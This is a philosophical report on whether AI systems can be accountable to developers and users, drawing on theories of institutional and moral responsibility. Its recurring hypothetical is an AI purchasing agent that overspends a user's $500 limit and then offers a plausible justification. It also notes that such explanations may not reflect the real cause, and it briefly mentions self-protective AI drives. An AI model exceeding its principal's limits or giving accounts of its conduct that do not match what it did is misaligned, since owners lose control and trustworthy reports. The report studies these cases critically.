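# Can AI systems be accountable to their developers and users without normative understanding?

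## What it means to hold someone to account

To be accountable is to owe an explanation of what one did and why to someone who may judge the answer and act on that judgment. A treasurer is accountable in this way to the members of a club, a minister to parliament, and a surgeon to a medical board. In cases like these the accountable party is a person or a group of people, and it is usually assumed that they understand the rules they work under. Software now does work of the kind that used to require an accountable person, such as answering customers, writing and running programs, and buying things. Whether such a system can itself be accountable to the company that trained it or the person using it depends in large part on whether accountability requires *normative understanding*. This means grasping why a norm applies and what it requires, beyond producing behaviour that fits it. Philosophers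 disagree about whether accountability requires this, partly because they use "accountable" in different senses.

Most of the systems in question run on a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Repeated prediction produces sentences, but to make the model a usable assistant, developers add *post-training*: they show it examples of good answers, score the answers it generates, and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage determines much of what a system will and will not do. An *AI agent* is a language model with access to tools, such as a browser or a payment card, running in a loop in which the model proposes a step, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes such agents as pursuing open-ended goals over long periods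 with minimal human intervention.

Suppose the owner of a small firm gives an AI purchasing agent the company card, asks it to restock the office, and tells it never to spend more than $500. The agent spends $740. When the owner asks why, it gives a fluent justification that a conscientious employee might also have given: the supplier's discount ended that evening, a larger order lowered the price per item, and the owner had complained a week earlier about running out of paper.

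### The institutional relation

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), traces it to Norman England, where in 1085 William I required the property holders of his realm to render a count of what they possessed. Today it is mostly citizens who demand an account from those who govern them. Bovens, a scholar of public administration, wanted a definition narrow enough to determine whether a given official or agency is subject to accountability at all. He defines it as a relation between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum may question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Here, *institutional accountability* refers to this relation.

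An actor can be a person or an organisation, and so can a forum, such as a superior, a journalist, a court or an audit office. The forum need not have given the actor its task, and need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually has to leave enforcement to parliament. Consequences must be possible, though some scholars hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who think an actor who faces no possible sanctions is merely volunteering information. The sanctions need not actually be used. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many forums lack formal power to punish, and because forums also approve and reward. Publishing information to nobody in particular, however complete, does not count as accountability on this definition because no specific forum scrutinises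 it.

The public-administration scholar Thomas Schillemans divides the process into three phases, which Cranefield and Oren (2026) adopt in their survey of the field in *Designing for Accountable Agents*. In the information phase, the actor reports on its conduct. In the debating phase, the forum assesses the report and asks for more information, while the actor answers and defends itself. In the sanction phase, the forum reaches a judgment and decides whether to impose a sanction. An accountability relation can be strong in one phase and weak in another. Jonathan Fox, whose work Cranefield and Oren also survey, calls accountability "soft" when an institution has to answer questions but nobody can sanction it or make it compensate anyone, and "hard" when somebody can.

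The purchasing agent seems to fit most of this definition easily. The owner is a forum, the overspend is conduct, the agent has offered a justification, and the owner can ask further questions or take the card away. Very little of that depends on what goes on inside the agent. Two details of the definition are harder to satisfy. First, Bovens writes that the actor "must feel obliged to come forward", which, taken literally, adds a psychological condition to an institutional definition. He may have meant only that the account is not optional, since he was writing about officials and contrasting this obligation with being free to give any account one likes. Second, the actor must justify its conduct, which means putting forward considerations as good reasons for it under some norm. Whether a language model does that, or only generates text of the right form, is in dispute.

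### Three senses of moral responsibility

Moral philosophers tend to start from people's responses to one another's conduct, such as admiration, contempt, disapproval, resentment and gratitude, and ask what someone must be like for those responses to fit. In 1996 Gary Watson distinguished two "faces" of responsibility, which Levy summarises in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* (2005). A person is responsible in the *attributability* sense for an action that expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. She is responsible in the *accountability* sense if others may fairly sanction or benefit her because of what she did. David Shoemaker argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that a full theory also needs a third conception, *answerability*, and he later built a book on the division. The definitions below follow that book as presented in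 Talbert's review, *Responsibility from the Margins* (2016).

- **Attributability** has to do with character. An action is attributable to an agent when it expresses her own cares and commitments, and the fitting responses are kinds of admiration and disdain.
- **Answerability** has to do with judgment. An answerable agent is open to the demand to give her reasons and to defend or revise them. Shoemaker makes the demand comparative: why did you do this instead of that? To be a proper target of the question, she must be able to see what counted in favour of the alternative.
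- **Moral accountability** has to do with regard for other people. An agent who is accountable in this sense is a fitting target of blame, resentment or sanction when she violates a demand, and of gratitude when she does better than anyone could demand. Anger of this sort, Shoemaker argues, calls on the wrongdoer to take up the perspective of the person she slighted, so she has to be capable of doing that.

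On Shoemaker's analysis, a psychopath who torments someone for fun is responsible in one sense but not in the other two. His character is cruel, so disdain for him is fitting. But he has serious trouble seeing other people's interests as reasons at all, which puts him largely outside answerability, because he was never in a position to weigh those interests and get the balance wrong. His impaired empathy also puts him outside moral accountability, because anger that demands he appreciate what he has done cannot get through to him. Someone can also be accountable without being fully answerable. Talbert reports Shoemaker's view that some adults with mild intellectual disabilities are poor targets for criticism of their moral judgment but entirely fair targets for the demand to feel what they have done to someone.

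Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, rejects this division and argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Much of their dispute over accountability concerns Shoemaker's two stories about an imaginary couple, George and Martha. In the first, George misses Martha's hints every year and gives her carnations, the flowers she likes least, until she quietly gives up on their anniversary. In the second, she finds proof of his affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks Martha holds George answerable in the first story and accountable in the second. Smith retells the first so that Martha finally loses her temper. Smith points out that nothing about George has changed, and that it would be odd if Martha's reaction could determine which sort of responsibility he bears. In her view, he is answerable in every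 version because his conduct reflects his evaluation of reasons, and the affairs are simply a much worse failure. She treats what Shoemaker calls accountability as answerability for breaking a specific moral obligation to others.

For ordinary adults, the disagreement between Shoemaker and Smith is mostly about how to classify cases whose verdicts nobody doubts. For an AI system that has some of the relevant capacities but not others, it could determine whether the system is morally responsible at all. Such a system might be responsible in one sense but not the others if Shoemaker is right, whereas on Smith's view a system that is not answerable is not morally responsible in any sense.

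Smith also distinguishes a request for a cause from a demand for justification. "Why are you so short?" can at most be a request for a cause, since nobody can sensibly demand that a person justify her height. "Why did you spend 740 dollars?" could be either. If a programmer finds that the purchasing agent's software compared each item with the limit and never added up the total, the owner has learned the cause. The agent's message about discounts and paper answers the demand for justification, but on Smith's view it is a real justification only if the purchase reflected an evaluation of reasons that one could reasonably expect the agent to defend.

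### Why one word covers both relations

Everyday English uses "accountable" for both an institutional relation and a moral one. This is usually harmless, because an adult who breaks a rule at work tends to be accountable in both ways. A nurse who falsifies a chart has to explain herself to the hospital, and her patients may rightly resent her. The two relations are easy to merge because both involve demands, answers and sanctions, and "answerability" is a technical term in both political science and ethics. In public debate, people also use "accountable" as little more than praise. Bovens observes that in this broad sense accountability comes close to "a sense of responsibility", and that languages such as French, German and Japanese have no exact equivalent that distinguishes it from responsibility. These overlapping uses cause a good deal of confusion. A review of 217 articles on the accountability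 of non-governmental organisations, cited by Cranefield and Oren, found 113 different conceptions of it.

In less typical cases, one relation can hold without the other. As Talbert remarks, people can feel angry blame towards the dead, who will never explain themselves to any forum. Conversely, a military commander may have to answer for events under her command solely because of her rank, even if nobody thinks she personally did wrong.

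With AI systems, it is risky to assume that answering to a forum and being a fitting target of resentment go together. A firm's ability to log, question and restrict an agent does not show that it makes sense to resent the agent. Nor would proof that resentment towards software is always misplaced show that a forum gains nothing by questioning the software.

### People, systems and users

"AI accountability" can refer to three different questions. Most of the literature is about whether *people are accountable for* an AI system. Nguyen and colleagues adopt Maranke Wieringa's formulation, in which actors such as developers and users must explain and justify a system's design, use and outcomes to forums such as regulators. One problem for this kind of accountability is a possible "responsibility gap", a harm for which no person seems to meet the conditions of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia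 of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) credits the idea to Andreas Matthias.

This report is mainly about a separate question, whether the system is itself accountable. Cranefield and Oren note that computer scientists usually treat software as an object of accountability, something for people to track and constrain. They ask what it would take for a software agent to participate in accountability by giving accounts and demanding them. In their fictional example, a supply robot on an earthquake relief mission arrives hours late, and the condition of the wounded worsens. The human operator asks why it did not take the direct route, and it answers that a rescue robot was in the way. Asked why it did not request a new aerial map when it ran into an uncharted hazard, it cites a rule that allows such requests only when the current map is at least a day old. Its map was two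 hours old. The operator lowers the threshold to one hour for all the robots and sends an aerial drone with the urgent supplies.

This story includes all of Schillemans's phases, the last as a remedy, and nobody blames a robot. The story is a fair reason to think that machines could usefully take part in institutional accountability, but it depends on these robots having explicit rules and plans and reporting them correctly. A language model's explanation of its conduct is also generated text, and the way it is generated doesn't guarantee that it matches whatever produced the conduct.

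The remaining question is whether an AI system may in turn hold its users to account. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* that it should. An assistant that accepts any treatment and any request may leave users to harm themselves, teach them to expect the same indulgence from other people, or help them injure third parties. They propose that the system's engagement depend on how the user behaves. It can distance itself, for instance by answering abuse in a cooler tone, disengage, for instance by refusing to help with cheating in an exam, or discourage the user by pushing back and prompting reflection. The response should be proportionate, starting with the milder measures.

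Lange and colleagues expressly distinguish this from the accountability of developers, and they do not discuss whether the assistant must answer for its own conduct, but their concept of accountability bears on that question. They understand accountability as a set of mechanisms for evaluating and sanctioning failures to meet moral standards, and they think a party can be held accountable for violating a norm only if it is responsible for the violation. In their proposal, the assistant holds the user accountable, and users ordinarily meet this condition. If the same condition applied to the assistant, nobody could hold it accountable without first showing that it is responsible for something. Bovens's definition does not include this condition, but it requires an exchange that Lange and colleagues leave out, since a user who merely gets a cooler tone has suffered a consequence without being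 asked for an explanation.

### Developers and users as forums

If an AI system owes anyone an account, it owes one first to its developer or its user, and these two are in very different positions. Often another company sells the user a product built on the developer's model.

The developer writes the general norms. These include the *usage policy* (the written rules on what people may use the system for and what it may do) and the standards the developer uses to score answers in post-training. Users write particular norms, such as the 500-dollar limit, within the bounds the developer sets. Their claim to an account rests on having delegated power to the system, even though they did not write the policy and many have never read it. Staffan Lindberg, another of the scholars in Cranefield and Oren's survey, says that accountability follows a transfer of decision-making power, and that whoever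 transferred the power may require a justification for its use and take it back if necessary. By that standard, the owner of the firm is a forum in the full sense, because the agent was spending the owner's money on the owner's instructions.

Access to the system is more unequal. A developer can run the same request a thousand times, compare versions of the model, search the training data and measure activity inside the network. A user typically sees the output and perhaps a log of the agent's actions. If the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers set during training), a user with enough skill and hardware can run some of the same tests, but few users are in that position.

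Developers and users also differ in the sanctions they can impose. The possible sanctions for software are restriction, retraining and deletion, and developers can use all of them. Users can correct the agent, narrow its permissions, stop using it or complain to the developer. Their position is roughly that of Bovens's ombudsman, who can question and judge but depends on others to impose heavier consequences. A user's reprimand normally leaves the underlying model unchanged and affects the agent only while it remains in the conversation or in stored memory. Retraining changes the model that a great many agents run on, including agents that have never overspent. It is then unclear whether the agent that made the purchase or the model behind it has faced the consequences.

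The agent cannot provide some remedies. It could cancel the order, but it has no money of its own to make up the 240 dollars, so a person or a company would have to pay any compensation.

Developers can therefore learn a good deal about the overspend without questioning the agent, and can retrain the model whatever it says. The firm's owner relies mainly on the agent's explanation and has few ways to check whether it is true.

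## Why many philosophers say the accountable party must understand the demand

Philosophers developed the case for requiring normative understanding by thinking about human beings, and many of them start from Strawson's (1962) lecture on determinism, *Freedom and Resentment*. Strawson tried to reconcile two groups. One held that if determinism is true, nobody deserves blame or punishment. The other replied that blame and punishment improve behaviour whether or not determinism is true, and that they need no further justification. Strawson thought the second group was right not to worry about determinism, but that its account of blame left out something vital.

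### Resentment, excuses and exemptions

Strawson looked at how people react when others treat them well or badly. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt far more. Strawson calls responses such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness *reactive attitudes*. They are reactions to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show in what they do, and they rest on a demand that others treat us with a reasonable degree of regard. We make the same demand on behalf of third parties when we feel indignation, and of ourselves when we feel guilt.

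Two kinds of plea, excuses and exemptions, can make resentment give way. Excuses such as "he didn't know" and "he was pushed" show that someone who caused an injury still met the demand for regard, and they leave him as open as anyone else to resentment for what he does next. Exemptions such as "he's only a child" and "he's a hopeless schizophrenic" withdraw the demand itself. Towards an exempt person we tend to take what Strawson calls the *objective attitude*, and see him as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". This attitude allows fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. We may negotiate with such a person, but we can at most pretend to reason with him. We can also take this attitude to an ordinary adult for a while, as a matter of policy or to escape the strain of a relationship, though Strawson doubted that human beings could keep it up towards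 everyone.

Strawson's exemptions include the person who cannot feel guilt, remorse or any sense of obligation, and who is "wholly lacking, as we say, in moral sense". Strawson thinks that, to the extent that we see someone this way, we do not see him as subject to moral obligations. Punishing such a person also seems to have a different meaning. An offender who is capable of guilt can accept a penalty as his due, and the people who impose it still regard him as a member of the moral community who has violated its demands. A penalty might deter or restrain someone without moral sense, but he could not accept it as his due.

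Strawson did not explain why some agents are exempt from resentment. Watson (2012), in *La responsabilité et les limites du mal*, the French version of an essay he first published in 1987, points out that exempt agents often do show ill will. A child can be malicious, a psychotic person can be hostile, and a sociopath can be indifferent. If resentment is a reaction to ill will, it is unclear why we should suspend it in these cases. Strawson's rivals can answer that the child's conduct was determined, or that blaming him would do no good. Watson looked for an explanation that Strawson could accept, and proposed that exemptions mark the limits of intelligible moral demand. On this account of blame as *moral address*, to resent someone is, at least implicitly, to address a demand to him, which makes little sense if he cannot understand it.

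Watson's proposal keeps the contrast between blaming people and regulating them, though not everyone thinks Strawson himself drew it so sharply. McGeer (2014) reads Strawson's defence of responsibility as openly consequentialist, meaning that it rests partly on what our practices achieve.

### What the agent has to be able to do

Philosophers in this debate all agree that responsible agents need some kind of competence, but they disagree about whether a general ability to recognise and weigh reasons is enough, or whether the agent also needs *moral competence*, the ability to appreciate the force of moral reasons in particular. Macnamara, in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, distinguishes three ways of arguing from the nature of blame that responsible agents need moral competence. Some appeal to the sanctions that blame disposes us to impose, others to the ill will we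 attribute to the wrongdoer in blaming them, and others, following Watson, to the message that blame carries.

R. Jay Wallace argues that it is unfair to hold someone to a demand, and to make her suffer sanctions for violating it, if she could not have seen the reasons for it or could not have acted on them. In his view, a responsible agent therefore needs *reflective self-control*, which consists of the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to govern her conduct by them. A person with a severe compulsion may have the first power but lack the second.

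John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza start from control over action rather than the nature of blame. Their theory is a version of reasons-responsiveness, which *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* describes as a dominant account of accountability. It divides responsiveness into *receptivity*, the ability to recognise reasons, and *reactivity*, the ability to act on them, and it requires much more receptivity than reactivity. The agent must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral ones, but for reactivity it is enough that she would act on some sufficient reason in some circumstances. A shoplifter who knows why theft is wrong, but would put the goods back only if a policeman were watching, meets both requirements. A very self-disciplined person who could never see someone else's loss as a reason for anything does not meet the receptivity requirement.

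Stephen Darwall asks for a more specifically social ability, which he calls second-personal competence. An agent who has it can recognise another person's authority to make a claim on her, and can take the claim itself as a reason. This matters because someone who makes a demand wants more than a result. Macnamara gives the example of telling her children to clean their rooms. If their grandmother overhears and does it for them, the rooms are clean, but Macnamara has not got what she wanted, which was for the children to act on her say-so. Suppose again that someone is standing on your hand. Wallace's agent must be able to see that your pain is a reason to move, and Darwall's must also be able to see that your telling him to get off gives him a further reason, because it is your hand.

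David Shoemaker, whose three kinds of responsibility the previous section described, thinks blame also invites the wrongdoer to feel what the injured person feels. He therefore emphasises the capacity for what he calls identifying empathy. This is the most emotional of the four requirements. A cold man could meet Wallace's requirement but not Shoemaker's if he saw that other people's pain counts against hurting them, and reliably acted on this, but never shared what they feel.

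### The argument in numbered premises

Macnamara shows that Watson, Darwall and Shoemaker nonetheless share an argument. In this report's terms it runs as follows:

1. A morally accountable agent is a fitting target of blame.
2. Blame is addressed to the wrongdoer, which means that it seeks a response from that person in particular.
3. A person is a fitting addressee only if she has the capacities needed to give that response.
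4. The response that blame seeks is sincere acknowledgement of fault, typically guilt expressed through apology and amends.
5. Only an agent who can appreciate the moral significance of what she did can sincerely acknowledge fault.
6. Therefore, a morally accountable agent must be able to appreciate the moral significance of what she does.

The third premise relies on the general point that someone who cannot do what a role requires cannot fill that role. For example, someone who cannot make a promise cannot be a groom. The conclusion requires the agent to have a capacity, but not to use it. A wrongdoer who responds to blame with a shrug or a counter-accusation is still accountable as long as she could have acknowledged her fault. The argument also does not assume that blame is appropriate whenever someone has this capacity, since blaming a fully competent person might have terrible consequences.

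The second premise is the most contested, because people often keep their resentment to themselves. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon objects that blame is a change in one's attitude to someone, and that only its expression communicates anything. Macnamara answers by distinguishing a message from the act of sending it. A "No Trespassing" sign that is still in the garage is already a message, and she thinks unexpressed resentment is one too. Resentment represents someone as having done wrong, and its function is to bring that person to see that he did wrong, as he does when he feels guilt.

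She uses "function" in the biological sense, in which the heart's function is to pump blood. A thing's function is an effect that past instances had often enough to help explain why the thing still exists. Resentment produces guilt, guilt leads wrongdoers to repair relationships, and repair holds moral communities together. Those communities raise people who care about moral values and feel resentment when others violate them.

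This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for its first step is thin. Macnamara cites research showing that distressed faces often evoke sympathy and fearful faces evoke fear. She acknowledges that she has no comparable evidence that resentful faces produce guilt, and relies on everyday experience instead. The same research found that angry faces evoke fear, which casts some doubt on the fourth premise. If anger has survived partly because it makes other people back off, then one of the responses it seeks requires no grasp of morality. Macnamara notes that critics could argue that the reactive attitudes seek some response other than acknowledgement of fault, but she sets the objection aside because nobody had yet published it.

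### Children and animals

Young children are a hard case for the argument because adults blame them long before they can respond fully. Strawson says that parents cannot take either of his two attitudes in a pure form, because the child is increasingly capable of moral relationships but not yet truly capable of them. Their treatment of the child is therefore a compromise that keeps shifting, and punishing a child is both like and unlike punishing an adult. Strawson describes the change as gradual, with "rehearsals" that "insensibly modulate towards true performances."

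A defender of moral address can accept all this. A four-year-old may understand that hitting his sister hurts her, and be sorry, while having no idea what is wrong with breaking a confidence. It then makes sense to address a complaint to him about the hitting, but not about a broken confidence. On this view, accountability varies by degree and by subject matter. Strawson's remark about rehearsals also suggests that adults sometimes make a demand of a child before he can understand it, because this is how he comes to understand it. Blame of that kind is partly training, but the training is meant to make him able to answer for himself.

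Animals raise a different difficulty. Herdt, in *Responsible Agency*, observes that holding one another responsible depends on social expectations and emotional reactions, many of which we share with other social animals. A dog that has stolen food may cower when its owner shouts, but it might only be afraid of the shouting. Even if its behaviour also changes lastingly, by the fourth premise this is the wrong sort of response unless the dog can acknowledge having done wrong.

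Watson later made a related point with Psychlops, an invented creature simpler than any dog. Psychlops can judge that food tastes good and that this is a reason to eat it, but all its practical judgments derive from judgments of this kind. If it kills you for food, its conduct in some sense implies that your death does not matter. Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, quotes Watson's verdict that Psychlops is "too simple a creature to be malicious, as distinct from ferocious". Acting on reasons is evidently not enough for cruelty, let alone for moral accountability.

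### Psychopaths

Psychopaths are a harder case, because they reason and plan like other adults. They can state moral rules, often fluently, but seem not to feel bound by them. The psychopath in this literature is somewhat idealised. Dana Nelkin, whose view Talbert criticises, stipulates a generally rational person who cannot see other people's pain as a reason not to hurt them. *Responsibility status of the psychopath (2008)* presents the psychopath as a case on which two camps disagree. One holds that general practical rationality is enough for responsibility, and the other holds that a responsible agent must also grasp distinctly moral reasons.

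Whether real psychopaths fit this description is partly an empirical question. Much of the discussion concerns the distinction between moral and conventional rules. Hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, whereas speaking without raising a hand is wrong only because the teacher forbids it. Some findings suggest that psychopaths treat all wrongdoing as a breach of convention, and some philosophers have inferred that they are less responsible for it. Shoemaker (2011) argues in *Psychopathy, Responsibility, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* that the distinction is too fractured to support this inference. He agrees that psychopaths lack moral accountability, but his argument is a reason not to judge someone's moral understanding by how they classify rules.

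Baxter, in *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, notes that philosophers have given several reasons for concluding that psychopaths are not morally responsible. Some say psychopaths lack moral understanding, others that they lack moral rationality or personhood, and others that they are incapable of full reactive attitudes. In his doctoral thesis, Baxter (2017) defends a more limited exemption. He argues that psychopaths are not mistaken about the facts that bear on their choices but are unresponsive to certain kinds of reasons, and so are not responsible for failing to act on those reasons. This leaves open whether they are responsible for other failings.

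Watson thinks psychopaths are responsible in one sense but not in another. Talbert reports that Watson considers them "not just dangerous but cruel". They deliberate, and they can endorse the pain they cause and oppose someone's aims simply because those aims are hers, so cruelty is attributable to them. But they are not morally accountable, because they lack the capacity for mutual recognition that would make it intelligible to hold them to moral demands. Shoemaker agrees on both points but gives impaired empathy a larger role.

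Nelkin thinks Watson concedes too much. She argues that failing to respect someone is very different from disrespecting them, and that psychopaths, like Psychlops, only fail to respect. She imagines a psychopath with friendlier tastes, who enjoys watching other people have a good time and likes causing it. She says we would not call him kind, because he does nothing for anyone's sake, and that by the same standard his unfriendly counterpart is not cruel.

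### Blame without moral competence

Talbert, Scanlon and Angela Smith take the opposite view. They hold that if cruelty is attributable to someone, he is also open to resentment. Talbert compares two people who knowingly injure you to get something they want. They act for the same reasons, without considering whether the injury is justified. One has an ordinary moral capacity that she did not use, and the other is a psychopath who never had it. Talbert does not think this unused capacity can make only the first person open to resentment. The psychopath, as a reasoning being, has also judged that your welfare gave him no reason to stop.

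Talbert also thinks that Nelkin's argument proves more than she wants. If conduct is disrespectful in the relevant way only when the wrongdoer understands a moral claim and rejects it, then the capacity to understand is not enough. A careless wrongdoer who is capable of understanding her victim's moral standing does not knowingly reject it if it never crosses her mind. We could then blame only people who knew at the time that they were doing wrong, and Talbert points out that this would excuse many ordinary wrongdoers. Some philosophers accept a version of this result. Gideon Rosen argues that all blame must trace back to some instance of knowing wrongdoing, and concludes that we can rarely be sure that anyone is blameworthy.

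This is a serious problem for Nelkin, who uses moral competence to characterise the attitude behind the act. It is a much smaller problem for the argument from moral address, on which the wrongdoer needs moral competence so that she can respond to blame, whatever was going on in her mind when she acted. You can bring the careless person to see what she did to you, but not the psychopath. Wallace's argument also still works, because the fairness of a demand depends on whether someone could have met it, and an unused capacity is relevant to that.

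To resist the argument from address, the dissenters must reject its second premise. In an earlier paper that Macnamara discusses, Talbert grants that some blame seeks contrition or reform from the wrongdoer, but says that other blame is protest. Someone may protest simply to affirm her own moral standing, without expecting or even wanting to change the wrongdoer's mind. Smith also understands blame as protest, and adds that the acknowledgement it seeks may come from the rest of the moral community. When people today condemn long-dead slaveholders, they want their contemporaries to keep recognising that the victims were wronged.

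Macnamara replies that a thing can have one function while people use it for something else. A stapler that holds a door open is still for fastening paper, and resentment may still have the function of eliciting guilt when the person who feels it has some other aim. She adds that people do not choose their emotions as means to ends, so Talbert's talk of aims fits spoken blame better than felt resentment. The second point seems right, but the first is less decisive, since it shows only that resentment can have this function while the person feeling it has a different aim. Talbert and Smith could accept that eliciting guilt is the usual function of resentment and still deny that resentment is out of place where it cannot do so, much as propping a door open with a stapler is not a mistake.

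In the 2021 paper, Talbert gives a different defence, based on how resentment represents its target. An emotion is fitting when it represents its object accurately, as fear does when the thing feared is dangerous. If resentment includes the thought that the wrongdoer could have recognised the moral reasons against what he did, it misrepresents the psychopath. But it may include only the thought that someone intentionally and without justification treated me in a way I did not deserve, which can be true of a psychopath. Talbert adds that if resentment does include the more demanding thought, there is probably a closely related blaming emotion that does not.

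This last move makes the dispute partly about what to call blame, though the psychopath is still a different kind of target from everyone else. Someone who feels Talbert's second emotion towards a psychopath is still responding to a person's judgment about her, so she has not adopted Strawson's objective attitude. But if she hopes for remorse from him, he cannot give it.

### Whether answering takes as much understanding as being blamed

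The argument in numbered premises is about moral accountability, so it does not show that answerability requires the same understanding. Giving a reason does not involve guilt, so someone might defend a decision intelligently without being able to feel remorse for it.

A psychopathic financial adviser who empties his clients' pension accounts can explain why he used one bank instead of another, compare the risks and admit a miscalculation. If asked why it did not matter to him that his clients would be poor in old age, he can say only that it didn't. Smith and Talbert think this is still an answer, and a damning one, because it reveals how he weighed other people's interests. On their view, general competence with reasons is therefore enough to make him answerable and, because they think blame requires nothing more, blameworthy too.

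Shoemaker's comparative test gives a different result. The adviser passes it for his choice of bank but fails it for the theft, because he never could see his clients' poverty as a reason to leave their money alone. On this view, answerability on moral questions requires moral understanding in the form of judgment, whereas moral accountability depends on being able to take up another person's feelings. Some people, such as the adults with mild intellectual disabilities whom Shoemaker discusses, are better able to take up others' feelings than to make moral judgments.

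## The case that AI systems lack the understanding accountability needs

The psychopathic adviser doesn't care about his clients, but he wants to be rich, dreads prison and understands what it means to give his word. Several philosophers think that today's AI systems lack even this. They argue that these systems feel nothing, that they make statements without committing themselves to them, and that their training makes every rule something a large enough benefit can outweigh. Someone could reject any two of these arguments and still accept the third.

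### What cannot feel cannot value

Philosophers of mind use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It would give to charity, keep promises and insult people as we do, without ever feeling sympathy, guilt or pain. She thinks algorithms already resemble it in part, because they help decide who gets a job or goes to jail and there is nothing it is like to be one. Her answer is that neither zombies nor algorithms can be moral agents, because they lack *sentience*, the capacity for at least some experiences of pleasure and pain. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

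1. A morally accountable agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for a moral reason, an agent must value something, such as another person's welfare.
3. A being that feels nothing values nothing.
4. AI systems feel nothing.
5. Therefore, AI systems are not morally accountable.

A neighbour might offer to carry someone's heavy shopping because he knows how aching arms feel and wants to spare them that. If a robot makes the same offer, Véliz says, the heavy bags are an instruction to it and not a reason to help. Its "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. A creature that cannot feel anything cannot feel guilt or compassion, though she does not think sentience is enough for moral agency, since psychopaths feel pain and still fall short of it.

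Véliz admits she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, just as she cannot prove it of rocks, and she puts the burden of proof on anyone who says they have feelings. Language models complicate this a little because they can produce text about having feelings, but a system trained on human writing would probably do that whether or not it had any.

Most of the dispute is about premise 3. Véliz supports it with two claims. The first is that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having experienced pain. The second, which comes from David Hume, is that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. If Hume was right, a being without sentiments could believe that an act was cruel and have no inclination to avoid it.

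The claim about knowledge has to allow for how much people learn about suffering from what others tell them. Véliz accepts that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, and that donors who have never been destitute can understand why extreme poverty is bad. She says they extrapolate from their own suffering. But a few people are born unable to feel physical pain. A woman with this condition can learn from others that a broken arm hurts, how the pain compares with that of a burn, and how long it lasts. If she deliberately broke someone's arm, nobody would excuse her for not knowing what she was doing. Understanding why it is wrong to cause physical pain therefore does not seem to require having felt it.

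A defender of Véliz can reply that this woman has been lonely, frightened and disappointed, so she knows from her own life what a bad experience is like. Testimony only has to tell her that a broken arm is bad in another way. An AI system would have no such experience to connect the testimony to. The defender can add that testimony often gives people moral knowledge without moral understanding. Someone who learns from a trusted friend that a business practice is wrong may be unable to say why, or to recognise the same wrong in another trade.

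This reply works only if the missing understanding is a kind of feeling. The person who relied on her friend lacks an explanation of who loses out from the practice and why they have a complaint, and the friend could give her one without her feeling anything new. If moral understanding is the ability to explain, draw consequences and judge new cases, then a system without feelings might have it, and tests could provide evidence either way. If it also includes knowing what suffering is like, a system that feels nothing lacks it by definition. Véliz would then need a separate argument that accountability requires knowing what suffering is like.

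Véliz's reason is presumably the claim about motivation, because a zombie most obviously lacks concern for anyone. But followers of Kant deny that moral action needs a prior sentiment, and even a follower of Hume may doubt that every desire has to be felt. A person's wish to keep her job can shape her whole working day without her noticing it. Véliz discusses a related objection, that advanced AI systems will develop "drives" to protect themselves and acquire resources. She answers that these are only intermediate goals, without the felt pull that moves people, and that the system cannot step back and ask whether its task is worthwhile. This inability would be a serious defect in a moral agent, but it differs from a lack of feeling, and it is not obvious that a system without feelings must have it.

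Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that Véliz co-supervised, argues that moral agency does not require consciousness, so an AI system could in principle be a moral agent. But Semler concludes that existing systems are not moral agents, because they lack the mental states that intentional action requires and have little of the necessary moral competence. One can therefore agree with Véliz about present systems without accepting premise 3.

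Véliz also considers the objection that a machine which responded appropriately to moral reasons and to criticism would be a moral agent even if it felt nothing. She replies first that programmers can only give a machine stand-ins for moral reasons. A rule against making people cry fails when a child needs a vaccination, and each exception a programmer adds leaves other cases uncovered. This is a good objection to hand-written rules, but language models do not work from lists of such rules. Her second reply, which she considers more important, is that treating algorithms as moral agents would let the people who design and use them escape blame, while punishing a robot would be only for show. That may be a good reason not to call a machine a moral agent, but it does not show that no machine could be one.

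### Saying something and standing by it

Someone who thinks feelings are irrelevant to accountability may still doubt that an AI system can give an account of its conduct. To give an account is to make claims, and according to the philosopher Robert Brandom, making a claim means taking on a responsibility.

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) set out Brandom's view of assertion. A person who asserts something undertakes a *commitment*. She must defend the claim if challenged, accept what follows from it, and give up whatever is incompatible with it. If she says that an object is pure copper, she is committed to its conducting electricity and cannot then call it aluminium. Other speakers keep track of her commitments and of whether she has an *entitlement* to them, meaning adequate grounds.

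Making a claim can commit the speaker to act. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who confidently says that the house is on fire. The child has not really claimed this, because he has no idea that he ought to get out. Brandom also imagines a parrot that squawks "That is red" whenever it sees something red. People can learn from the parrot, as they can from a measuring instrument, but it has not committed itself to what follows, such as that the thing is coloured and is not green.

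Sparrow and Flenady think the outputs of AI systems are like a parrot's squawks. They argue that machines cannot assert anything, because speakers are responsible for what they assert and machines cannot be responsible for anything. A machine's output justifies a belief only when a person vouches for it, which means accepting the duty to defend it. Usually a manufacturer, a regulator or someone else has already done so, so people rarely notice that they are relying on anyone. A "testimony gap" opens when nobody will vouch for a system, or when the person who is supposed to vouch for it cannot check its outputs. In such a gap, a doctor who defends a diagnosis by citing the machine's output offers an excuse rather than a justification.

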